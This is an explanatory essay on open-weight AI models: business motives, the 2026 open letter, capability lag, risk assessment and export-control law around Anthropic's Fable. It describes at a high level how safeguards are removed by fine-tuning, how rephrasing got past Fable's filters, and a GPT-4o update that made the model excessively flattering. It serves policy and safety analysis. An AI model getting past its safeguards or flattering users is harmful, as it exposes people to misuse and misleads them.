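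The strategy suits a company less once it has a leading model to sell. Meta initially kept its Muse Spark models closed and began selling access to them. In October 2026 it partly reversed course by publishing the weights of Muse Spark Open (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). Meta gives as a reason that "we want everyone to have access to the best models" (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026), which is hard to reconcile with its decision to keep a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

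OpenAI made a similar choice in August 2025. It published two gpt-oss models under a standard open-source licence, and two days later released the stronger GPT-5 without its weights. That January, soon after DeepSeek-R1 appeared, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on open source. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* describes openness as part of "democratizing access". Releasing a weaker model lets a company reach developers who want weights without giving away its main product.

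That explanation doesn't fit DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which publish their strongest models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that openness earns respect and attracts talented people. Publishing weights also helps Chinese labs reach foreign companies, many of which would hesitate to send their data to a server in China but can run the weights on their own machines. The licence can serve as advertising too. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required the largest commercial users to display the model's name.

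Releasing open weights has helped labs win users. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla. However, OpenRouter's customers shop around for models, so these figures probably overstate the share of open models in the whole market.

Nvidia gains from almost any open model, because people who run models themselves need chips. Forlini notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large Nvidia customers, are trying to depend less on the company, partly by designing their own chips. That gives Nvidia another reason to want many buyers, and its Nemotron models give other companies something to run and adapt on its hardware.

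Amazon (2026) says it released Ergo because customers want to control their models, by running them on their own hardware or customising them with their own data. But Amazon also launched Ergo with a new chip system, as part of a push for cheaper AI that Fried (2026) covers in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that the model produces more than 400 tokens a second on Amazon's cloud service, and 2,200 in a limited preview on the company's newest chips. The licence suits Amazon's commercial interest because it leaves most customers free to use the model but lets Amazon negotiate with larger companies that want to sell Ergo as a service, as Amazon does.

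Customers who can afford the hardware benefit from control of their data, but those who use Ergo through Amazon's cloud don't get full control. Cornelißen points out that Amazon offers no way to keep processing within the European Union, so requests from Frankfurt may go to data centres anywhere in the world.

Public institutions have different reasons. Apertus, for example, gave Switzerland a model that no foreign company can withdraw. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. A country can also gain some independence by downloading a foreign model, but it still depends on the foreign developer for the next version unless it can train its own.

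Researchers depend on other people's releases in the same way. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Few universities could afford to train a comparable model.

### The letter of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and said it rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The announcement alarmed investors, and officials in Washington considered restrictions on Chinese models. A week later, on 24 July, a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort and notes that the letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot.

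The signatories argue that open models save money because companies, universities and public institutions can build on them without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. These users can keep the most expensive models for the hardest problems and use small, specialised ones for the rest. The signatories also argue that open weights lower prices by creating competition among model developers, cloud providers, chip makers and application companies, and that customers who hold the weights can't be locked into one supplier or lose what they have built on the model. The letter also defends distillation and asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, fund shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

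In a developer survey that Mozilla published, 79% used open models and 71% closed ones, with half using both, which suggests that many developers already match models to tasks. Open weights also limit a lab's power over price. When DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level in August 2026, customers could in principle move to another company hosting the same weights, a choice that customers of closed models rarely have.

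But the letter doesn't explain who will pay for training. If competition drives the price of using an open model towards the cost of running it, nobody can recover the training cost by selling access. Open models then depend on companies with other income, on investors or on governments, and any of these can stop paying, as Meta's changes in strategy suggest. Users must also pay to run the models, even when the weights are free. In Mozilla's survey, high infrastructure costs were the most common complaint, and developers put open models into production less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points.

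Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the first version of the letter, has 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Mistral, Palantir and Hugging Face. By 2 August there were 235, as Willison (2026) records in *Open letters about AI development*. The list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) later grew to about 270 and includes OpenAI, Google, Amazon, AMD and SpaceX. Many of them have something to gain:

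| Signatories | What open weights offer them |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Intel | More buyers for chips |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Google | More customers renting servers to run models |
| Together AI, Fireworks AI, Baseten | Models to sell access to without having trained them |
| Replit, Perplexity | Cheaper models for their products, and leverage over suppliers |
| Meta, Mistral | Freedom to keep publishing their own models |

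Michele Catasta, Replit's president, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which the whole industry would welcome. OpenAI's interest is less obvious, since cheap open models compete with its own. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may worry more about a government deciding which models companies can offer than about that competition.

Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Three days after it appeared, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but he disputed the letter's claims about safety. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Axios observes that closed labs stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. So both sides argued for the policy that suited their business. That doesn't make either argument wrong, but the number of signatories is poor evidence that the letter is right.

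### How far behind open models are

The value of an open model to users, and the threat it poses to closed labs, depend on how closely it follows the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this with the Progress Index, a score that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time:

lag = date of measurement − first date on which a public closed model scored at least as high

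Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days later, on 4 November. This lag grows each day until a better open model appears, and by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open model, Ergo, scores 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

On release day, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind by this measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95, so open models don't seem to be steadily closing the gap. In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin extended a trend line on another Artificial Analysis index and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December, the same day as Raschka's measurement. Dborin didn't trust the result, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. One reason for this stability, which Interconnects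 describes, is that the best closed models keep mastering new and more valuable tasks while open models catch up on the old ones.

Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, gives a similar average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI models can complete. Mozilla also estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the closed leader can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as the open leader can.

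In cybersecurity the lag seems to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills. The top open model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months before. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, matched a four-month-old Claude model on short tasks but only a seven-month-old one on longer simulated attacks. That gap of four to seven months was narrower than the six to ten months AISI had measured for older open models.

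The choice of tests matters as much as the subject. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the questions can leak into training data, so public scores may flatter open models. Amazon's comparison of Ergo with other models includes both kinds of test:

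| Coding test | Best open model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 77.9 | Fable 5.2, 75.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (public) | Ergo, 31.5 | Fable 5.2, 69.9 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own) | Ergo, 65.4 | Opus 5.5, 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own) | Ergo, 20.5 | Fable 5.2, 72.6 |

An open model leads on DeepSWE, but closed models are far ahead on the other public test and on both private ones, so the tests' difficulty may explain the gap as much as their secrecy does. A large gap in points can also be a fairly short one in time. On Ultra Long Horizon, the previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, scored only 7.3 and 5.7. Ergo scored well above both, and Amazon released it less than eight months after GPT-5.5 came out.

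All these measurements count from the date a closed model becomes available to the public. Raschka cautions that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept to themselves, in which case open models trail the labs' best work by more than the published lags suggest.

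## The risks of releasing weights and how they are judged

People who want to misuse AI already have search engines, older open-weight models and whatever they can get out of closed ones. Many researchers therefore judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what these tools already make possible:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it doesn't

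Nobody can observe both outcomes, so developers have to estimate the difference. They have to do this before release because they can't take the weights back.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for making the estimate. They worked through two examples, the search for flaws in software and the use of AI to turn photos of real people into sexual images:

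| Step | Software flaws | Sexual images without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, criminal groups or states automate the search for flaws | Individuals target people they know or public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | Attackers already have automated search tools | Photo editors and face-swapping tools already exist |
| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Websites can remove images, but little prevents their creation |
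| 4. Evidence of added risk | None known in early 2024 | Many real cases, and much less skill needed than before |
| 5. Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. Uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools and invest in them | People will go on misusing models that are already public |
| Marginal risk | Low | Considerable |

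The two results differ even though the models are equally open, so a general verdict on open weights is little help in judging any particular harm. The low rating for software flaws also goes out of date quickly, because it was based on there being no known cases in early 2024, when models were far worse at hacking than they are now.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. For example, researchers might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses but not check whether the same information is on the internet. The steps don't include weighing the risks of a release against its benefits, and they can't cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

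### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose testers ask untrained volunteers to do a harmless task that resembles one step of a dangerous project. With a new open-weight model, 30% succeed. How much the model adds depends on what the volunteers would otherwise have used (the numbers are invented):

| Alternative | Success rate | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 10% | 20 points |
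| Closed model with working safeguards | 12% | 18 points |
| Best existing open-weight model | 28% | 2 points |
| Closed model whose safeguards attackers can get around | 35% | Nothing |

A developer that wants to publish weights has a reason to choose one of the last two rows, and a critic has a reason to choose one of the first two. The choice between the closed-model rows depends partly on how well safeguards actually work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since people do get past their safeguards.

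Comparing each release only with the best existing open model can also let risk build up over many releases. Suppose developers accept any release that adds no more than 3 percentage points to the success rate, and each new model adds 2. After ten releases, the rate has gone from 10% to 30%, though every release passed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, warns that small increases can compound into a large one even if each seems acceptable.

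The obvious remedy is to limit the total risk as well as the increase. Such a limit has to stop the first model that would exceed it, because once that model is public, withholding another of the same ability prevents much less harm.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Testing a model only as released can miss much of the danger, because anyone can change the weights afterwards. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers therefore tried to make the most dangerous version of the model they could. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumes an attacker who has skilled engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but lacks the means to build such a model from scratch.

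OpenAI researchers trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing unsafe requests, then trained it further in biology and hacking. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

The model improved substantially in biology, partly because it now answered questions it had previously refused. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

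The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. No model, including o3, completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of the code for flaws, but the failures would probably attract attention on a live system.

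OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the two questions behind the decision to publish. One was whether an attacker could raise the model to the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices real help with creating known biological threats. The other was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The company's safety advisers concluded that the model stayed below High, and another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be small but cautioned that the results were noisy and that developers should also consider absolute risk.

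The comparisons may overstate gpt-oss's marginal risk because Wallace and colleagues gave the rival open models no such training, so those models' worst case is probably worse than their scores suggest. The biology comparison may also understate the risk, because it used a version of o3 without refusals, on the assumption that a determined attacker could get as much out of the public version. If o3's safeguards in fact stopped most attackers, gpt-oss added more risk than the comparison implies.

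The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). In February 2026, for example, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The developer of an open-weight model faces the same uncertainty when deciding whether to release it but, unlike Anthropic, can't tighten its filters afterwards.

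Zhang also finds that developers often don't specify which attackers they have in mind. OpenAI's study is useful partly because it does, so readers can see that it doesn't cover a government with a much larger budget.

### What developers did in 2026

Government testers at Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the model's weights. Forkast reports that the model's safeguards failed to stop it carrying out offensive cyber operations. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, compared with 24% for an earlier open-weight model.

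American closed models did far better, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests that K3 may have learned largely from Claude's answers, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block it. If so, the filters on a closed model also limited what an open one could do. The assessment was a real outside check, but four days is little time to act on a bad result.

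Z.ai went more slowly with GLM-5.3 in August. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings before Z.ai offered it more widely through a service. The company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from an interested party, since Z.ai co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

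Tse and colleagues also observe that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools. Some developers have published even less. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

### Keeping dangerous abilities out of the weights

Training can teach a model to refuse, but people who have the weights can remove the refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of open-weight language models with their safeguards deliberately disabled are already in circulation. Users can also weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose. Filters that a developer supplies alongside the weights are even less of an obstacle, because users can leave them out.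 Researchers have therefore looked for protections that are harder to undo.

The most promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms associated with dangerous biology, which removed 8 to 9% of the collection. Another version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were probably harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

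The filtered models had little knowledge of the dangerous subjects but did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated ones. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 further training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after the initial training had failed with less than a tenth as much further training.

That is a strong result for a cheap method, but the conditions were favourable. The unfiltered model answered only about half the questions correctly on a hazardous biology test where guessing would get a quarter right, so there wasn't much knowledge to remove. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filtering. The 300 million tokens were equal to only about 0.05% of the text the models had trained on, and an attacker with the budget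 that OpenAI imagined could train them on much more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found through a search tool.

Weaker filtering may have no effect. For gpt-oss, OpenAI removed some hazardous text and roughly halved the data from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues found no substantial difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a model with similar general abilities whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. This fits the experiments with invented biographies, since halving the number of copies of a fact still leaves many to learn from.

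Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best on whole scientific fields and poorly on very narrow topics or general tendencies, such as rudeness. Hacking is also difficult to filter, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how the judged risk of a release depends on the model it is compared with. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the company announced the model and the limits on its hacking ability together. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, which was already public, had scored 33%. The filtering made K3.1 Pro less risky than the version Moonshot could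 have released, but the model still scored 48 percentage points higher than its predecessor, and the filtering had cancelled only about a sixth of the possible gain.

K3.1 Pro is K3 after further training, so the filtering presumably affected only that later stage, not what K3 had already learned. The scores also don't show how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore, which OpenAI's study was designed to measure.

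Tamper-resistant training works on the finished model rather than the original data, training it in a way that should make harmful fine-tuning slow and expensive. So far, these methods have mostly failed. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo them within several hundred training steps, often far fewer. A related method, unlearning, tries to erase knowledge from a trained model but tends to hide it instead. Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can defeat any model's safeguards, so the realistic goal is to make this too much trouble for most attackers.

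The methods can still complement each other. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding a tamper-resistance method to filtered models helped against dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which filtering alone can't stop. No combination they tried withstood an attack that used both such information and further training.

Modular training is meant to gather a chosen ability, such as advanced virology, in a separate group of weights that the developer can leave out of the published files. In principle, one training run could produce both a full model for approved laboratories and a reduced one for everybody else, whereas data filtering would need two runs. The separation has to happen during training because researchers can't reliably find and remove a subject afterwards. Anthropic and the company AE Studio published research on this method in July 2026. According to Tse and colleagues,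 researchers have demonstrated it only at small scale, so nobody knows whether the separation would hold in a model with trillions of parameters, or how quickly an attacker could train the missing ability back in.

### Do open weights favour attackers or defenders?

In their July 2026 open letter, Nvidia and many other companies also argued that open weights are good for safety. On Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business.

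Open weights help people find problems and test safeguards, but they make it harder to get fixes to users. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could do this testing, and outside researchers have used DeepSeek R1 to study a model close to the frontier. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and restored the previous version for everyone. It couldn't do that with its open-weight model gpt-oss, because each user decides whether to replace a downloaded copy.

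The claim about defenders depends on four premises:

1. Open release gives defenders and attackers the same model.
2. Defenders gain at least as much as attackers from holding the weights.
3. Defenders can find and fix a weakness before attackers exploit it.
4. Most of the people at risk get the fix quickly.

The first point is true, but it leaves out the option of giving defenders the model before attackers. The organisations with access to Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws while attackers had no comparable public model. Publishing the weights immediately would have removed that head start. However, Anthropic chose which organisations got access, and everyone else had to wait.

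The best evidence for the second premise is that defenders can run an open model on their own computers, adapt it to their systems and keep confidential code private. Hugging Face reportedly used an open-weight model in its own defence in July 2026. A closed service can be less useful in an emergency because filters that block an attacker's questions about malicious code may also block a defender's. But a legitimate company can usually apply for wider access to a closed model, while an attacker has to hide from the provider. With open weights, the attacker has no provider to hide from. One successful defence shows that open models can help defenders, but not whether defenders or attackers gain more overall.

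Cybersecurity experts disagree most about the third premise. Kapoor and colleagues point out that defenders know their own systems better and can search their code before releasing it. Zhang replies that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them, and that defenders can't yet trust AI tools enough to use them on critical systems. Zhang also cites an early poll in which experts tended to expect attackers to have the advantage, at least in the short term. The fourth premise is fairly strong for software, because a company can send a fix to millions of computers at almost no cost, although many organisations are slow to install it.

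Amodei's argument is strongest in biology, because immunity can't be distributed over the internet. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into production, as evidence that a defence takes years even in the best case. Even if a model gave equal help to someone making a virus and someone making a vaccine, the virus could cause enormous harm before the vaccine was ready.

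Amodei also worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials, though this is much less certain. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the necessary information. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs laboratory skills and materials, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious requests. But those studies tested models that are now very old, and by July 2025 OpenAI was treating one of its products as High capability in biology as a precaution.

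So the claim that openness favours defenders is plausible in cybersecurity but weak in biology, where the third and fourth premises mostly fail. Amodei wants rigorous tests before release to settle such questions. Tests can help establish how much a model would assist an attacker, but they can't establish how quickly hospitals, vaccine makers and governments would respond.

### Releasing in stages

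Staged release is an alternative to publishing the weights at once or never publishing them. Bengio and colleagues describe it as giving access to progressively larger groups and letting auditors examine the full model beforehand. They also say that developers should evaluate the risks of open-weight models before releasing them, including what an attacker could do by fine-tuning them.

Özcan and colleagues proposed in 2025 that how openly a model is released should depend on how safe it has been shown to be, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They were concerned that companies apply very different standards, so one developer can decide that a model is too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar model after hardly any testing.

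The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues turns the idea into three zones:

| Zone | Risk, including from modified versions | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable | Publish the weights with documentation and basic safety measures |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, or only to approved users, or through a service |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release |

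To place a model in a zone, the developer considers what attackers could make it do, who they might be, and where people will use it. The developer then compares this danger with society's ability to withstand the harm. A model in the yellow zone today could therefore move to green once software companies have fixed the flaws it can find. The framework sets stricter limits for open models than for closed ones because fewer controls remain after release. It also requires developers to review periodically whether a series of small increases in risk has changed what they should accept.

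But the placement is a judgement, and two honest developers could place the same model differently. A developer with a commercial reason to publish will also be tempted to rate its model green. The framework leaves out the risk that people lose control of an AI system, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk. Amodei, by contrast, wants models tested for alignment problems as well as for biology and hacking capabilities.

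Staged release is useful only if a bad result at an early stage can stop the later ones. The early stages also involve far fewer people than the final release, so some problems will probably appear only once the weights are public. If a model is found to belong in the red zone after that, its developer can do little more than ask websites to remove it and warn the people who might be harmed.

Rival developers can also undermine a careful release decision by publishing an equally capable model. Amodei proposes mandatory testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, in every country. That would require the Chinese government's agreement, which Amodei thinks may be possible for biological weapons because China also has an interest in preventing them.

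## How law treats weights

Governments have much more legal control over weights a company keeps secret than over weights it publishes. A hypothetical case helps compare the rules. A lab in China trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on chips subject to American export rules, and the model turns out to be very good at attacking power grids. The lab posts the weights on a public website under a standard open-source licence, and people in many countries download them.

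### Are weights an export?

American export law covers software and technical information as well as goods, so a company may need a licence from the Commerce Department to send a controlled file abroad. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the department added model weights to its control list for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a classification called 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning.

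The bureau planned to refuse licences by default for most of the world, because a single diversion could give a terrorist group a model permanently. It made exceptions for 18 partners, such as Japan and Germany. Companies based there could hold the weights without a licence, even in most other countries, if they met certain security requirements.

The rule put no new restrictions on access through apps or programming interfaces, so foreign customers could still have used the most advanced models. But it applied to weights made abroad if the developer had trained them on chips covered by American export rules.

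Published weights were exempt. The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that for now the benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since nobody would have a reason to steal it. Each stronger open model from China would therefore have released more closed American models from control, giving foreign labs an odd influence over American policy.

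eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* contains an older and broader exemption. Most software and technology falls outside export control once it is publicly available with no restrictions on sharing it further, and posting it on a public website is enough. But files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm frame stay under control even if they are online, as does some encryption software. The government could try to write a similar exception for dangerous weights, but it would probably face a free-speech challenge, because American courts have treated source code as protected speech. It is unsettled whether the same protection covers weights, which nobody writes by hand.

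Companies never had to comply with the 2025 rule, because the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule two days before the deadline of 15 May 2025. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security told officials not to enforce it and promised a formal repeal and a replacement. More than a year later, Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, described the licensing requirement as "currently not enforced".

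If the rule had survived, it could have covered the imaginary Chinese lab's weights while they were secret. The lab would have needed an American licence to send them to one foreign partner, but not to publish them for everyone. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help with open-weight models, "but only at the right chokepoints". The supply of chips is an obvious one, since controls on chips take effect before there are any weights to publish.

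### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both. The controls required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

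Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The order was in some ways stricter than the 2025 rule, which didn't restrict hosted access and let American companies' foreign employees work with controlled weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, object that up to 70% of technical staff at leading labs were born abroad. That figure overstates the order's effect, because the order didn't apply to citizens or permanent residents, but it would still have kept some of Anthropic's engineers from accessing the models they were supposed to fix.

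The government acted on a report from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and also a competitor. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) relays accounts that Amazon's researchers got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities just by rephrasing a question. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

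Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every other model that Anthropic later tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an interest in these results, but if they are right, Fable added almost no risk, and the order took a useful tool from defenders without denying attackers anything. About 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar complaint in an open letter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*.

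The dispute lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for tests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce".

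### Is using a hosted model an export?

Fable's weights stayed on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, and its users received only answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers which part of this the government could treat as an export:

| Possible export | Who or what a control would reach | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who can access them, and anyone who receives a copy | Ordinary customers never receive them |
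| Particular answers | Text that helps someone make or use a controlled item | Most answers have nothing to do with such items |
| Access to the model | Every foreign user | Using a service is not obviously receiving technology |

Export law applies most clearly to the weights, because they are the technology itself. But the order also covered ordinary customers, so the government needed one of the other legal theories to justify that.

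For foreign nationals inside the United States, export control would have to rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in America as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting someone use Fable isn't a release, because the user never receives the weights, the architecture or the code, and the Commerce Department decided in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't count. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

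The government's best reply is that access lets foreign labs distil the model. The essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work out the source code from object code, yet giving object code to a foreign national in the United States isn't a deemed export. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model one. The analogy isn't perfect, because Anthropic has reported distillation on a very large scale. Still, it shows that under the current wording, a release depends on what a company hands over, not on what a determined recipient could reconstruct.

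The theory about answers is more promising but narrower. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and working attack code might qualify. According to Just Security, frontier models can probably already generate controlled technical information. That would justify restricting those answers, but not a foreign user's request for help with a spreadsheet. To defend a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block the dangerous answers, which was the point the two sides disputed.

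The order didn't resolve these problems. It cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the order applied to all foreign nationals. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible on its face but doubted that remote use counts as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover such use.

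Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

An order like this would be useless against the imaginary Chinese lab's model, because no single company can switch off weights that people have already downloaded. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* makes the same objection to the June order, noting that Chinese labs released strong open models in the same week. One of those labs, Z.ai, published GLM-5.2 the day after Fable went offline and presented the ban as evidence that customers couldn't rely on American models.

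### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft therefore distinguishes possession from use much as the withdrawn American rule did, a distinction that the June order against Anthropic did not make.

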